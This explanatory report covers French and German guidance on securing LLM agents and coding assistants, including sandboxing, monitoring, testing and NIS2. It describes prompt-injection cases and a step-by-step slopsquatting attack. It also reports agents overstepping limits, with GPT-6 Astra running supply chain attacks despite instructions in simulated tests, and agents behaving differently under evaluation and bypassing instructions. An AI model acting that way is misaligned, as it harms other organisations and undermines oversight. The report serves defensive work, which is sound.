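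Blocking sensitive actions from the moment the agent reads an outside email until its next task is not enough if the agent's notes carry text from the email into that task. The ministry could label each note with its source and restore the block whenever the agent loads a note that came from outside. It could also give the agent no memory for sensitive work. Employees would then have to repeat their preferences each time, which seems a minor inconvenience.

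If a model writes a note after reading an outside email, the software has to label the note as outside text, even if it quotes nothing from the email. After a few months, almost every note could have that label, which would make the labels less useful. Deleting old notes regularly would help more than a complicated system of labels.

### How much a sandbox contains

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can use only certain files, network connections and computing resources. Suppose Léa's agent writes a short program to calculate average fares from a spreadsheet. The program runs in a sandbox that contains a copy of the spreadsheet and has no network connection, and the system deletes the sandbox after the calculation. A malicious instruction in the spreadsheet could still make the average wrong, but it could not change the original file or send data to anyone.

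Some experimental evidence supports this principle. *IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a system that isolates the execution of LLM-based applications, and the researchers conclude from their evaluation that isolation can considerably improve security. They released the code and worked with LlamaIndex to make the system available through its software. The evaluation doesn't measure how well all six principles work together.

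Most useful agents need some contact with the world outside the sandbox. If the fares agent has to download the latest inflation figures, the ministry must open a connection, and the agent can misuse any access the connection gives it. The ministry could avoid this by downloading the figures itself and putting them in the sandbox, but a task such as negotiating with suppliers by email has no equally simple solution.

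A sandbox also can't stop an agent from leaking information in the output it is supposed to return. If the agent puts a salary in its summary for Léa, the salary leaves the sandbox with the summary. This is one reason to limit what goes into the sandbox.

### Monitoring at the speed of software

Alice lost her session because she repeatedly tried to open forbidden files. An agent could make the same number of attempts in a second, so an analyst may respond to an alert too late. FedScoop recommends refusing requests outside the agent's role and reducing or withdrawing its privileges when its behaviour changes materially.

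The word "controlling" in the fourth principle matters because a control can stop the agent's next action, while a log helps investigators explain an incident. If the agent uses Léa's account, stopping it also locks her out. A separate identity lets the ministry close the agent's session and leave her account open.

Automatic controls need to be accurate. ANSSI's June 2025 summary makes a low rate of false alarms and missed attacks a precondition for using monitoring in access decisions. Suppose the ministry's monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, and a typical task involves 500 requests. If errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm during the task is

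*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

If every alarm stopped the agent, more than a third of harmless tasks would fail. The ministry could instead take away the agent's access to sensitive files after the first alarm and close the session after several. Hard limits, such as Léa's lack of access to the decree, should not depend on the monitor.

ANSSI and BSI also want it to be transparent how LLM systems make decisions. This is difficult for the model but much easier for the access decision. The log can record that the decision point refused Léa access to the decree because her role doesn't include draft law, and an auditor can check whether the rule was right.

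### Learning about attacks, and training staff

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their techniques. If another ministry finds a malicious invitation that manipulates a popular agent, Léa's ministry can search its logs for the same text, add it to its filters and suspend the affected function until it has tested a fix. Many organisations use the same few models, so one technique may work against all of them. This makes sharing information quickly especially valuable, although it doesn't help the first victim.

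The list of agents and connections has to be complete, or the warning will not reach the right people. ANSSI asks organisations that adopt zero trust to map their applications, data, users, devices and the connections between them. An agent that an employee set up privately will be missing from that map.

ANSSI says the zero trust paper is meant to make IT professionals more aware of the challenges of deploying LLM systems. Other employees need training too, because they decide what to delegate. Léa should know that giving the agent twelve selected reports is safer than giving it a whole drive, and that a polished summary may contain something an attacker wanted her to read. Training won't prevent every mistake, so nothing important should depend on it alone.

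### Several models working together

An organisation may divide a task among several agents, with one searching files, another writing a letter and a third sending it. If an email manipulates the first agent, the last may never see that email, only an ordinary-looking request from inside the ministry.

*Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) surveys systems in which several language models collaborate on devices at the edge of a network. It distinguishes threats within a model from threats between models, and concludes that perimeter defences are inadequate for these systems. This is compatible with ANSSI's advice to keep a perimeter, because a firewall still blocks outsiders even though it cannot determine whether one internal agent should follow another's instructions.

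In the ministry, the sending agent should check the original user and task instead of trusting the writing agent. Each agent should also pass on no more access than it has itself:

*rights of the next agent ⊆ rights of the agent that calls it*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first group is also in the second. If Léa's task allows only the twelve reports, no agent further down the chain can use that task to obtain the decree. Without this rule, the first agent could ask a more powerful one to fetch the decree.

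The rule controls access but doesn't guarantee accuracy. A manipulated search agent could give the writing agent a false fare, and the rule wouldn't stop the sending agent from sending the letter.

### When no outsider is attacking

An agent can also exceed its instructions without being attacked. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tests in 2026, GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and may bypass system-level instructions, the general instructions a developer gives the model.

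An instruction such as "Do not leave the test network" is only text that the model may fail to follow, whereas a firewall that blocks internet access doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Authorisation and sandboxing therefore work in much the same way whether an unwanted action results from an attack, a misunderstood task or a bad plan.

The other principles need some adjustment for cases where an agent misbehaves without an attacker. An input filter for malicious instructions may find nothing, because there are none. Output restrictions still help if they apply to the actions the agent proposes. Monitoring has to cover any request outside the task as well as known attacks. Threat intelligence should include incidents with the same model elsewhere, even those that involved no attacker. Staff need to know that an agent's strange behaviour is worth reporting even if the security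 team finds no intruder.

Test environments deserve attention because people tend to think of them as harmless. A team may give an agent under test a months-old shared password and an internet connection so that it can install software. If the agent reaches another organisation's system, that organisation bears a risk it never accepted. The team could put the software the test needs on an internal server and close the internet connection. It also needs a way to stop every copy of the agent at once, without relying on the agents to stop themselves.

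The ministry should keep these access limits after launch, even if the agent does well in tests, and relax them one at a time, if at all. If an agent can behave differently when it is being evaluated, the tests may underestimate what it will do in production.

EBIOS makes it easy to miss risks such as an agent misreading its task, because its second workshop starts with pairs of attackers and goals, and these risks involve neither. A team can use the 2024 edition's option to include unintentional risks and add a scenario in which the agent uses all its permissions in the worst way. The agent's access rights then determine the severity.

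### How much autonomy remains acceptable

ANSSI and BSI want people to supervise critical decisions, so agents can't have full autonomy over them. For other tasks, an organisation must still decide how much autonomy to give an agent. Even if it follows all six principles, "residual risks may remain", according to the paper, quoted in Privacy Daily. BSI recommended zero trust again in its later guidance on evasion attacks, according to Paganini, and considered agents especially at risk, according to The Decoder.

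The international guidance on agents from May 2026 is more direct about where to begin. It was written by agencies including the Australian Signals Directorate and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cybersecurity centres. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the guidance recommends starting with low-risk, clearly defined tasks and never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. It also advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put resilience before efficiency. An appendix lists the ordinary cybersecurity measures that should be in place before an organisation uses agents.

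This advice complements the six principles, which can help the ministry limit an agent but not decide whether to have one. An agent that reads twelve reports and writes a draft for Léa is a reasonable start. One that negotiates contracts by email has to read outside text, access internal files and send messages, so the safeguards would either leave a serious risk or remove most of the benefit.

ANSSI has published little of its own on agents since then. The two joint publications from 2026 on its AI page, a list of components for an AI software bill of materials and the G7 declaration, are not guides to building agents. The zero trust paper is still the most specific publication on the page. Organisations that want to follow it have to write the access rules themselves, and for most of them, existing permissions will probably be a poor starting point. If Léa can already open 40,000 files,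 the ministry needs to review her permissions before it gives her an agent.

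## AI coding assistants

Mistakes in AI-generated source code can become vulnerabilities in finished programs. ANSSI gives the example of a development assistant that malfunctions without being attacked and generates vulnerable code. The organisation uses the code in a business application, and an attacker later exploits the flaw. Recommendations R30 to R32 of the 2024 guide deal with generated code, and the coding-assistant report of October 2024 covers the subject in more detail.

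### R30 to R32

Developers usually keep a project's files in a repository, which also stores the history of every change. Adding a change to that history is called a commit. In R30, ANSSI asks organisations to:

- forbid the automatic execution of generated code in the development environment
- forbid automatic commits of generated code to repositories
- add a tool to the development environment that finds and fixes weaknesses in generated code
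- check that the libraries the code refers to are harmless
- have a person regularly check the quality of the code that the AI produces from fairly demanding standard queries.

The two bans ensure that generated code does nothing until a person acts. If an assistant writes a script to delete temporary files but specifies the wrong folder, the developer has a chance to notice before running it.

The last item describes a periodic test of the tool, so R30 does not require anyone to read every generated line. The coding-assistant report is stricter and says developers should generally check and understand all generated code.

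In R31, ANSSI strongly recommends against using generative AI to write blocks of code for critical modules, which are those that handle cryptography (including authentication and signatures), manage access rights or process sensitive data. A block is a complete unit such as a function, a class or a script, so a developer could apparently still accept a single-line suggestion.

In R32, ANSSI recommends making developers aware of the risks and, optionally, training them to write better queries. In a footnote, it suggests generating the code, running a static analysis tool on it, and then asking the AI to fix the flaws the tool found.

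### The coding-assistant report

ANSSI (2024) expected coding assistants to become an indispensable part of software development. *German-French recommendations for the use of AI programming assistants* (ANSSI and BSI, 2024) offers advice on using them securely and begins with their benefits. Besides writing code, assistants can find errors, write test cases, explain unfamiliar code to new employees and produce documentation. The report cites a 2018 estimate that developers spent more than 17 hours a week on debugging. The agencies also hoped that assistants would one day translate old programs, such as those written in Cobol, into modern languages, but in 2024 the models still made too many errors.

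The risks and the main advice are as follows:

| Risk | How it causes damage | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Code, passwords or keys reach the provider and may enter its training data | Ban private accounts; check the contract; keep secrets out of queries |
| Automation bias | Developers accept convincing but faulty code | Train staff to challenge answers; discuss generated code in team reviews |
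| Poor quality or security | The model repeats outdated practices from its training data | Review the code; use tests and vulnerability scanners; label generated code |
| Invented packages | An attacker publishes malicious code under the invented name | Check unknown libraries; use an allowlist, a sandbox and an SBOM |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in a package's documentation changes the suggested code | Ask the provider what protection it has; don't click on generated links carelessly |
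| Poisoning | Malicious public code enters the training data | Record which AI tools and libraries each project uses |
| Extensions | An added function acts for the developer and can reach logs or mail | Limit extensions and audit what they connect to |

The agencies want managers to carry out a risk analysis before introducing a tool, and to tell staff which tools they may use with which data. They also recommend a trial phase with measurable goals. They advise developers to learn the tool's limits and share their experience with colleagues. The agencies worry that programmers who rely too much on AI could lose the skill to review code, and want them to be able to work without the assistant during an incident.

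### How often generated code is insecure

The report takes its figure on insecure code from *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a study of an early version of GitHub Copilot by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021). The researchers wrote 89 scenarios in which an obvious solution could be insecure, basing most of them on a public list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Copilot suggested up to 25 completions for each scenario. The researchers checked the resulting 1,689 programs with a scanner and by hand, and found about 40% of them vulnerable.

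The report repeats this number correctly but doesn't mention that the researchers deliberately chose risky scenarios, so the number is not an estimate for code in general. It could also be too low for those scenarios, because the researchers looked for only one type of weakness in each. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a 2023 replication found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

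The problem still appears in more recent tests. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested seven models with 500 prompts each. On average, 55.8% of the outputs were vulnerable, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The prompts differed from those used in 2021, so the results don't show that models have got worse. None of the seven was a leading model by 2026.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) tested six frontier agents on 450 tasks. The instructions described what the software should do and left the agents to recognise the security risk themselves. The code usually worked but was rarely secure. Teams that rely on functional tests, one of the measures in the coding-assistant report, could therefore miss security flaws, because most such tests only show that a program does what it should.

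Asking for secure code helps. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved the server-side code that three agents wrote from scratch. But in *SecureForge* (2026), frontier models still produced vulnerable code more than 13% of the time when they were asked to be secure and given a scanner's guidelines. Automatically optimised instructions cut the rate of weaknesses by up to 48%. So the training in R32 is probably worthwhile, but it can't replace the scanner in R30.

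*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that agents wrote less secure server-side code when the surrounding code was insecure, and more secure code when it was secure. In C and C++ projects, every agent did worse in insecure surroundings than in secure ones. A company with a neglected code base should therefore expect worse results than benchmarks suggest, and may gain more from fixing its old code than from switching to a better model.

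### Why programmers trust insecure code

ANSSI cites a Stanford experiment in the 2024 guide, and the coding-assistant report uses it as evidence of automation bias. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave programming tasks to 47 people, of whom 33 had an AI assistant and 14 did not. Everyone could search the internet. The group with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed:

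| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The fifth task, in the C language, had mixed results.

The folder task shows how code can work and still be insecure. The assistant often wrote a function that checked whether a file's path began with "/safedir", the permitted folder. A normal request passes this check, but so does "/safedir/../payroll", which leads outside the permitted folder because the two dots mean "go up one folder". A developer who tests the function only with normal requests will conclude that it is finished.

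On every task, participants with the assistant were on average more confident than those without it that their answer was secure. Among those who had the assistant, participants who gave insecure answers tended to trust it more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 for those who answered correctly. One participant, unsure about a detail of a cryptographic key, decided to "trust my AI for now" and test it later.

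The experiment is weaker evidence than the report implies. About 85% of the participants were students, and the assistant used a 2022 model. When Perry and colleagues combined all the tasks and adjusted for participants' experience, the difference in security just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* describes another experiment, on C code, which found only 10% more security bugs among people with an assistant.

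The results for encryption and signing support ANSSI's decision to include cryptography in R31. But most people without an assistant also failed to produce a secure answer to either task, so keeping AI away from a cryptographic module doesn't make it secure if an inexperienced person writes it instead.

### Invented packages

Most programs use packages, ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model sometimes recommends a package that does not exist, and an attacker can take advantage of this:

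1. The attacker asks models ordinary programming questions and notes the invented names.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of them. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model recommends the same name.
4. The developer installs the package. The name now exists, so there is no error message.
5. The malicious code runs with the developer's permissions.

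This is a form of package confusion, sometimes called slopsquatting. It needs no access to the developer's company or to the model's provider.

The coding-assistant report takes its numbers from the 2024 preprint of *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025), a study later presented at a security conference. The study used 16 models to generate 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package references in the samples, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. Slashdot reported that 43% of the invented packages came up again in repeated queries, which makes them easier for an attacker to predict.

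The overall figure of 19.7% is accurate, but open-source models averaged 21.7% and commercial ones 5.2%. A company that applied the overall figure to a commercial assistant would have overestimated the assistant's rate almost fourfold. The report mentions that models differ a great deal but doesn't give the two averages.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models and checked the names against the live registries:

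| Models | Share of packages that did not exist |
|---|---|
| Commercial models, 2024 (Spracklen and colleagues) | 5.2% on average |
| Open-source models, 2024 (Spracklen and colleagues) | 21.7% on average |
| Five frontier models, 2026 (Churilov) | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Eight models, some very small, Python only (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026)) | 24.7%, or 11.5% with retrieval |
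| Local coding models (*Names Can Hurt* (2026)) | About 11% |

The methods differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The best models have hardly improved on the best of 2024, and small models are still much worse. DeepSeek V3.2, one of Churilov's five models, has openly available parameters and a rate of 4.8%, so openness no longer explains high rates.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common. If the registry allows one of those names, a single malicious package using it could reach users of several companies' assistants.

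Churilov found 2,282 invented package names and checked them about six months later. Somebody had registered 25 of them (1.1%), and at least one of these packages contained malware. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of the models' answers contained an invented name. If a company's developers asked 10,000 questions, they would get roughly 215 to 340 such answers, of which perhaps two to four would point to a package that somebody has since registered. Most registrations may be harmless, but one malicious package can be enough for an attack. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

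### What an allowlist, a sandbox and an SBOM can do

With an allowlist, developers can install only packages that the organisation has approved. An invented name then produces an error at step 4, and the malicious code is never downloaded. This is the best protection of the three, though somebody has to assess each new request. The agencies suggest checking when a package first appeared, how many people use it and whether anyone maintains it. Checking only that the package exists is not enough. In *Names Can Hurt*, a classifier flagged 179 of 823 package references, and about half of the flagged names existed on PyPI but had suspicious details. Some resembled the names of well-known packages.

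A sandbox limits what the code can reach at step 5, although it does not prevent the installation. If the development environment contains no customer data or passwords and has few network connections, there is little to steal. It no longer helps if the developer keeps the package and the company includes it in a product, because the product runs outside the sandbox.

Once someone discovers the malware, an ordinary software SBOM shows which products contain the package. But a package that stole a key during installation may never appear in an SBOM if the developer uninstalled it an hour later. The company would then have to check its installation logs.

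According to the UK government's guidance on coding assistants, a model can also invent a version number for a real package. An allowlist should therefore specify approved versions as well as names.

### Do review teams have to grow?

The agencies write that a gain in developers' productivity has to come with a matching increase in quality assurance, through more staff or through AI tools for the reviewers. The argument is mostly arithmetic:

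*review hours = number of changes × hours per change*

Suppose a company makes 200 code changes a week and each needs half an hour of review, for a total of 100 hours. If AI raises the number of changes to 300, the company needs 150 hours. Without more reviewers, each change gets 20 minutes instead of 30, or some changes have to wait.

How much the team has to grow depends on how much output rises, and in 2024 the agencies found the evidence on that inconclusive. In a survey by a provider of coding assistants, developers felt more productive the more suggestions they accepted. An independent experiment found no significant time saving, though participants liked the tool. Perry and colleagues mention a Google study of 10,000 developers in which code completion reduced the time for each round of coding by 6%. If that applied to all of a developer's work, output would rise by about 6% and the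 100 hours of review would become 106, an increase few companies would need to hire anyone to handle. These studies all tested tools that complete or suggest code, and agents that carry out whole tasks could have a much larger effect.

Google and Anthropic say that AI now writes most of their new code. That share doesn't measure how much more code they produce, but it suggests that their developers now spend less time writing code and more time directing and checking it. If so, review hours are a large part of the cost.

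Developers increasingly use coding assistants to support code review, according to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for borders and justice. *SecProbe* (2026) tested how well frontier agents find and repair vulnerabilities in 353 tasks. The best combination of model and software, which used GLM-5.3, fully succeeded in 28.33% of runs. Average scores were between 51 and 76 out of 100, so the agents often partly succeeded. AI could help with the additional reviewing by listing suspicious places, but a reviewer shouldn't approve code just because the list is empty.

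The agencies' claim therefore holds wherever output increases, although the growth need not be proportional. Automatic checks can do some of the work, and changing a button's colour needs less attention than changing the login page. For the trial phase, the agencies suggest measuring the amount of new code and the security team's workload before and after the tool arrives, which is a sensible way to decide.

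### Can R30 and R31 work with agents?

A coding agent typically writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. R30 would forbid the agent from running the tests automatically in the development environment. When ANSSI wrote the guide in April 2024, it had in mind assistants that mostly made suggestions, and a working group at Campus Cyber, a French cybersecurity hub, notes that the guide doesn't cover agents.

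If a person has to start each test run by hand and an agent needs 40 runs to finish a task, approval fatigue will soon set in. It would be safer to let the agent run its code freely in a disposable sandbox with a copy of the project, no passwords, and access only to approved packages. A separate sandbox arguably complies with R30, which bans automatic execution "in the development environment".

The ban on automatic commits is harder to reconcile with agents, because it applies to repositories in general. Many teams have a main branch, from which they build the product, and side branches for unfinished work. The UK Government's *AI Insights*, guidance for government developers updated in December 2025, relies on protecting the main branch. At least one colleague must review a change before it goes in, and developers should commit only what they understand. If an agent may commit to its own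 side branch, a person still decides what reaches the product. This fits the purpose of R30 but not its wording, so an organisation that must follow the guide strictly should let the agent save its work in a temporary copy and have a developer make the commit. Either way, the team should make sure that a commit on the agent's branch doesn't automatically start a build with access to passwords.

The British guidance is more permissive in general:

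| | 2024 guide | Coding-assistant report | UK guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attitude to the tools** | Caution | Use them after a risk analysis | Banning or delaying them has risks of its own |
| **Running generated code** | Not automatically in the development environment | Put the development environment in a sandbox | Keep production separate from development |
| **Adding it to the project** | No automatic commits | Developers check and understand it first | Colleagues review it before it enters the main branch |
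| **Critical modules** | No generated blocks | No special rule | No special rule |

The UK Government says an organisation that bans or delays AI coding assistants could fall behind in productivity, make its developers less happy and encourage shadow IT. ANSSI and BSI agree about shadow IT. But the UK Government also says the risk of using the assistants may be unacceptable if a team develops, maintains and deploys its service from a single environment.

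The UK guidance is too optimistic about testing. It describes the output of coding assistants as "deterministic and testable" and therefore easier to safeguard than free text, but later calls the underlying models non-deterministic. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* adds to the doubt by showing that code that passes functional tests is often insecure.

R31 is workable for cryptography. Most applications should use an established library, so they need little cryptographic code of their own, and an expert can write or review it. The rule is also workable for access rights if the code that manages them is in one place. A company can enforce it by denying the agent permission to change the folders that hold this code, which is more reliable than trying to recognise AI-written code afterwards.

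The third category, modules that process sensitive data, is too broad for many organisations. In a hospital's software, almost every module handles patient data, so R31 would exclude AI from nearly the whole program. The hospital could narrow the rule to the functions that decrypt, export or delete records and require a second reviewer for the others. This would depart from ANSSI's text, so the hospital should justify it in its risk analysis.

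Protecting a module also doesn't ensure that other code uses it properly. If an agent adds a page that shows invoices but doesn't call the function that checks access rights, any user might be able to read the invoices, even though a person wrote every line of that function. Reviewers should therefore check calls to critical modules and look for places where a call is missing.

### Company accounts and sensitive code

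Under R34, staff should never put sensitive data into AI services on the internet. The coding-assistant report, published about five months after the guide, recommends company accounts with clear contracts over private ones. The two recommendations conflict when the code itself is sensitive, because the code leaves the company's servers even under a good contract.

They are easier to combine if the company first decides which code is sensitive. ANSSI's list of sensitive data in R34 includes passwords, access keys and contracts but doesn't name source code. A web shop could reasonably use a cloud assistant through a company account for the code that displays its products. It should use a model on its own servers, or no model at all, for the code that detects payment fraud, because knowing the rules in that code would help a criminal.

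The assistant may cross this division unless the company prevents it. The UK government warns that a plugin can send the provider everything in the developer's workspace, including any secrets. A developer who asks about the product page could then upload the fraud rules because they are in the same project. The company should keep the page and the rules in separate repositories and remove passwords and keys from both. The agencies also want providers to show which information the model receives and to let users exclude certain folders.

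Hosting a model locally solves the confidentiality problem, which is why the coding-assistant report recommends it. But judging by the 2026 measurements, a model small enough for a developer's laptop may invent packages several times as often as a frontier model. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, retrieval roughly halved the rate for Python, from 24.7% to 11.5%, but this was still more than twice the rate for frontier models. A company should set up the allowlist before moving its sensitive code to a small local model.

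## Testing, legal force and use in practice

In its 2024 guide, ANSSI recommends testing an AI system's security (R23) and the quality of its answers (R24) before the system goes into production. Both recommendations belong to the deployment phase, when the organisation can still fix problems before users or attackers find them.

### Four kinds of security test

ANSSI lists four kinds of security test that an organisation can use. For the fictional ministry's assistant, they could look like this:

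- Penetration testers attack the ordinary components, such as the web server and the databases. One of them might try to open the vector database without a password.
- A tool checks the code that the IT department wrote for the email plugin, either by reading the source (static analysis) or by attacking the running program (dynamic analysis).
- Another tool sends the model hundreds of known attacks, for example queries meant to extract its training data.
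- An auditor designs an attack by hand for this particular system, such as the conference invitation with a hidden instruction.

The first two kinds find flaws that any business application can have. The automated attacks are easy to repeat, but an auditor can combine weaknesses that look harmless separately, such as a search tool with too much access and a plugin that can write to outside addresses.

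ANSSI wants the audit team to have training in AI systems and says organisations can hire a PASSI provider, a security auditor qualified by ANSSI. The PASSI requirements that the guide cites date from October 2015, years before anyone deployed an LLM assistant, so the ministry should also ask a qualified company which AI systems it has tested. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026), which turns ANSSI's recommendations into tasks, recommends PASSI auditors depending on how critical the system is, so a hospital could do without one for a canteen chatbot.

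### Tests of answer quality

For R24, Campus Cyber suggests automated tests and tests of robustness, answer quality and whether the system satisfies the business. It also warns organisations to define their quality measures carefully. For example, if a contract requires three months' notice before the end of the calendar year and the assistant answers "three months", a program that looks for the right number would accept the answer. A contract manager would reject it, because anyone relying on it could miss the deadline by most of a year.

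ANSSI notes that organisations can repeat these tests regularly after launch to catch malfunctions early. It doesn't say this about the security tests in R23, but they also need repeating after each model update.

### What a passed test shows

Because an LLM's answers vary, one passed test shows little. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that a vulnerable system passes *n* tests in a row is

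*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose the conference invitation works 2% of the time. If the ministry sends it once, the assistant has a 98% chance of passing. If the ministry sends it fifty times, there is still a 36% chance that every attempt fails and the team concludes that the assistant is safe. The ministry would need to send it 149 times for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

The same arithmetic applies to answers. If the assistant gets 300 out of 300 test questions right, its true error rate could still be almost 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). At 2,000 questions a day, that would be up to 20 wrong answers a day. This estimate assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of what employees ask, but a team that writes its own questions will probably choose clearer ones.

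Some developers set a model to choose the most probable token each time, which makes its answers more repeatable. This helps them reproduce faults, but an attacker can still get a different result by changing a few words in a malicious email.

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single successful attack proves that the attack can work. Tests of conventional controls are more informative than tests of the model. If the mail server blocks a message to an outside address, it will block the next one too, unless somebody changes its settings or the message takes another route. The ministry can check such a control with a few attempts, which is another reason to rely on it for the worst risks and treat the model's own resistance as extra protection.

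### Advice and obligation

The 2024 guide is not itself legally binding. ANSSI provides the recommendations "as is", for the threats known when it published them, and does not guarantee that they will suit a particular system. It wants an organisation's own IT administrators or security managers to approve them before the organisation applies them.

Some of the texts the guide cites are binding. One is "Cloud au centre", the French state's policy on cloud computing. Its rule R9 (unrelated to the guide's own R9) requires government departments that use a commercial cloud for particularly sensitive data to choose a host with the SecNumCloud qualification or a European equivalent. ANSSI says public administrations must apply this rule to AI. A model inherits the sensitivity of its training data, so the rule still applies if a ministry trains a model on such data and uploads only the finished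 model.

The ban in R34 on putting sensitive data into public AI services also overlaps with binding rules. Interministerial instruction 901 covers information marked "Diffusion Restreinte" (restricted), and general interministerial instruction 1300 covers classified information. Both can apply to private companies, so a defence contractor has a legal problem if an employee pastes a restricted document into a public chatbot. An employee who pastes in an ordinary business document, such as a supplier's price list, has probably only gone against ANSSI's advice.

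| Text | Who has to follow it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 guide | Nobody | Advice |
| "Cloud au centre" | State administrations | Binding when ANSSI cited it in 2024 |
| Instructions 901 and 1300 | Organisations that handle restricted or classified information | Binding when ANSSI cited them in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, cybersecurity of high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that provide these systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
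| French bill implementing NIS2 | At least 15,000 organisations | Not yet law on 19 November 2026 |
| ReCyF, ANSSI's list of measures for NIS2 | Nobody by default | Working version |

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where relevant, this includes measures against poisoning, inputs designed to mislead the model, and attacks on confidentiality, all of which the guide also covers. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

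Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. An assistant that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that looks up notice periods would not, even if both ran on the same model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate cybersecurity duty, but few readers of the guide will be among them.

The guide predates the Act's publication and doesn't mention it. A company can use R19 and R23 to prepare for Article 15, but it can't assume that following them makes a system compliant. Campus Cyber wants logs under R29 to meet the Act's requirements, and suggests that "critical actions" under R9 could include actions that are high-risk in the Act's sense. That suggestion is too loose, because the Act classifies systems and their uses, whereas R9 is about individual actions. A bank transfer can be critical under R9 even if the assistant that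 makes it is not high-risk under the Act.

### NIS2 and the French bill

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in critical sectors such as energy, health and transport. France should have implemented it by 17 October 2024. The National Assembly passed the bill at first reading on 17 November 2026, by 464 votes to 64, according to LCP's *Cybersécurité* (2026). The Senate had passed a different version in March 2025. A joint committee must therefore agree on a common text, which then goes to both chambers for a final vote, as Boursorama's *Les députés adoptent le projet de loi cybersécurité* explains. The bill had still not gone through the committee when the Prime Minister presented a cybersecurity plan on 19 November, according to Clubic's *Après le piratage du fisc et des frigos* (2026).

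LCP reports that the number of organisations with stronger cybersecurity duties would rise from 500 to between 15,000 and 18,000. The minister's figure is above 18,000. ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) describes the main duties in the Assembly's version:

- Organisations have to report a major incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.
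- They have to manage the risks in their supply chain, including dependence on one supplier and the difficulty of leaving it.
- Senior managers have to approve and supervise the supply chain measures, and can be held responsible for them.
- Fines can reach 10 million euros or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" organisations, and 7 million euros or 1.4% for "important" ones, whichever is higher.

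These duties are general, but they would affect AI systems. If an injected instruction made a hospital's assistant send out patient records, the hospital might have a day to raise the alert. The logs recommended in R29 would make this much easier. The maps of libraries and data sources in R3 and R4 would help with the supply chain duty.

ANSSI's *ReCyF* (2026), which the agency marks as a working version, lists cybersecurity measures for NIS2. According to ANSSI's *The NIS 2 Directive*, the agency shared the list on 17 March 2026 and encourages organisations that will come under the law to start preparing. The agency intends *ReCyF* to become the basis of French cybersecurity regulation, as it states in *Gestion des identités* (2026).

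The software company GitLab claims in its blog post *Directive NIS 2* that organisations applying ReCyF will be able to point to it during an ANSSI inspection. Even if the final law confirms this, the benefit would come from ReCyF, not the 2024 guide. A company with a limited budget that expects to come under NIS2 should therefore start with ReCyF and use the guide for the risks that its AI system adds.

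Binding rules for AI security may still follow. ANSSI says on its AI page that it promotes both applying existing cybersecurity rules and drafting new ones for AI.

### From recommendations to tasks

About 20 people produced Campus Cyber's implementation guide, which the government helped fund. The coordinators came from BNP Paribas and the consultancy Headmind Partners. The other contributors came from the defence ministry's AI agency and companies such as EDF, Renault, La Poste and Capgemini. ANSSI is not among the contributors, so the tasks in the guide are the group's own interpretation.

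Campus Cyber covers all 35 recommendations in ANSSI's order, which doesn't rank them by urgency. It lists tasks for each one and, for a few, offers a fallback for organisations that can't manage the full version. For R14, for example, an organisation that can't use a SecNumCloud host could spread its systems across several clouds by sensitivity. For six recommendations, including R13 on internet gateways and R29 on logs, the group considers ANSSI's text complete enough to apply and mostly repeats it.

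R9 shows how the method works. Campus Cyber turns the ban on automatic critical actions into four tasks:

1. List the critical actions in the organisation's IT.
2. Find out which of them AI systems already carry out.
3. Run regular awareness campaigns for developers, and perhaps collect their feedback to build realistic examples.
4. Add a human decision to each critical process.

The second task improves on ANSSI's text, which is written as if the organisation had no AI in use yet. An accounts department, for example, may already have automated its small payments without telling the security team.

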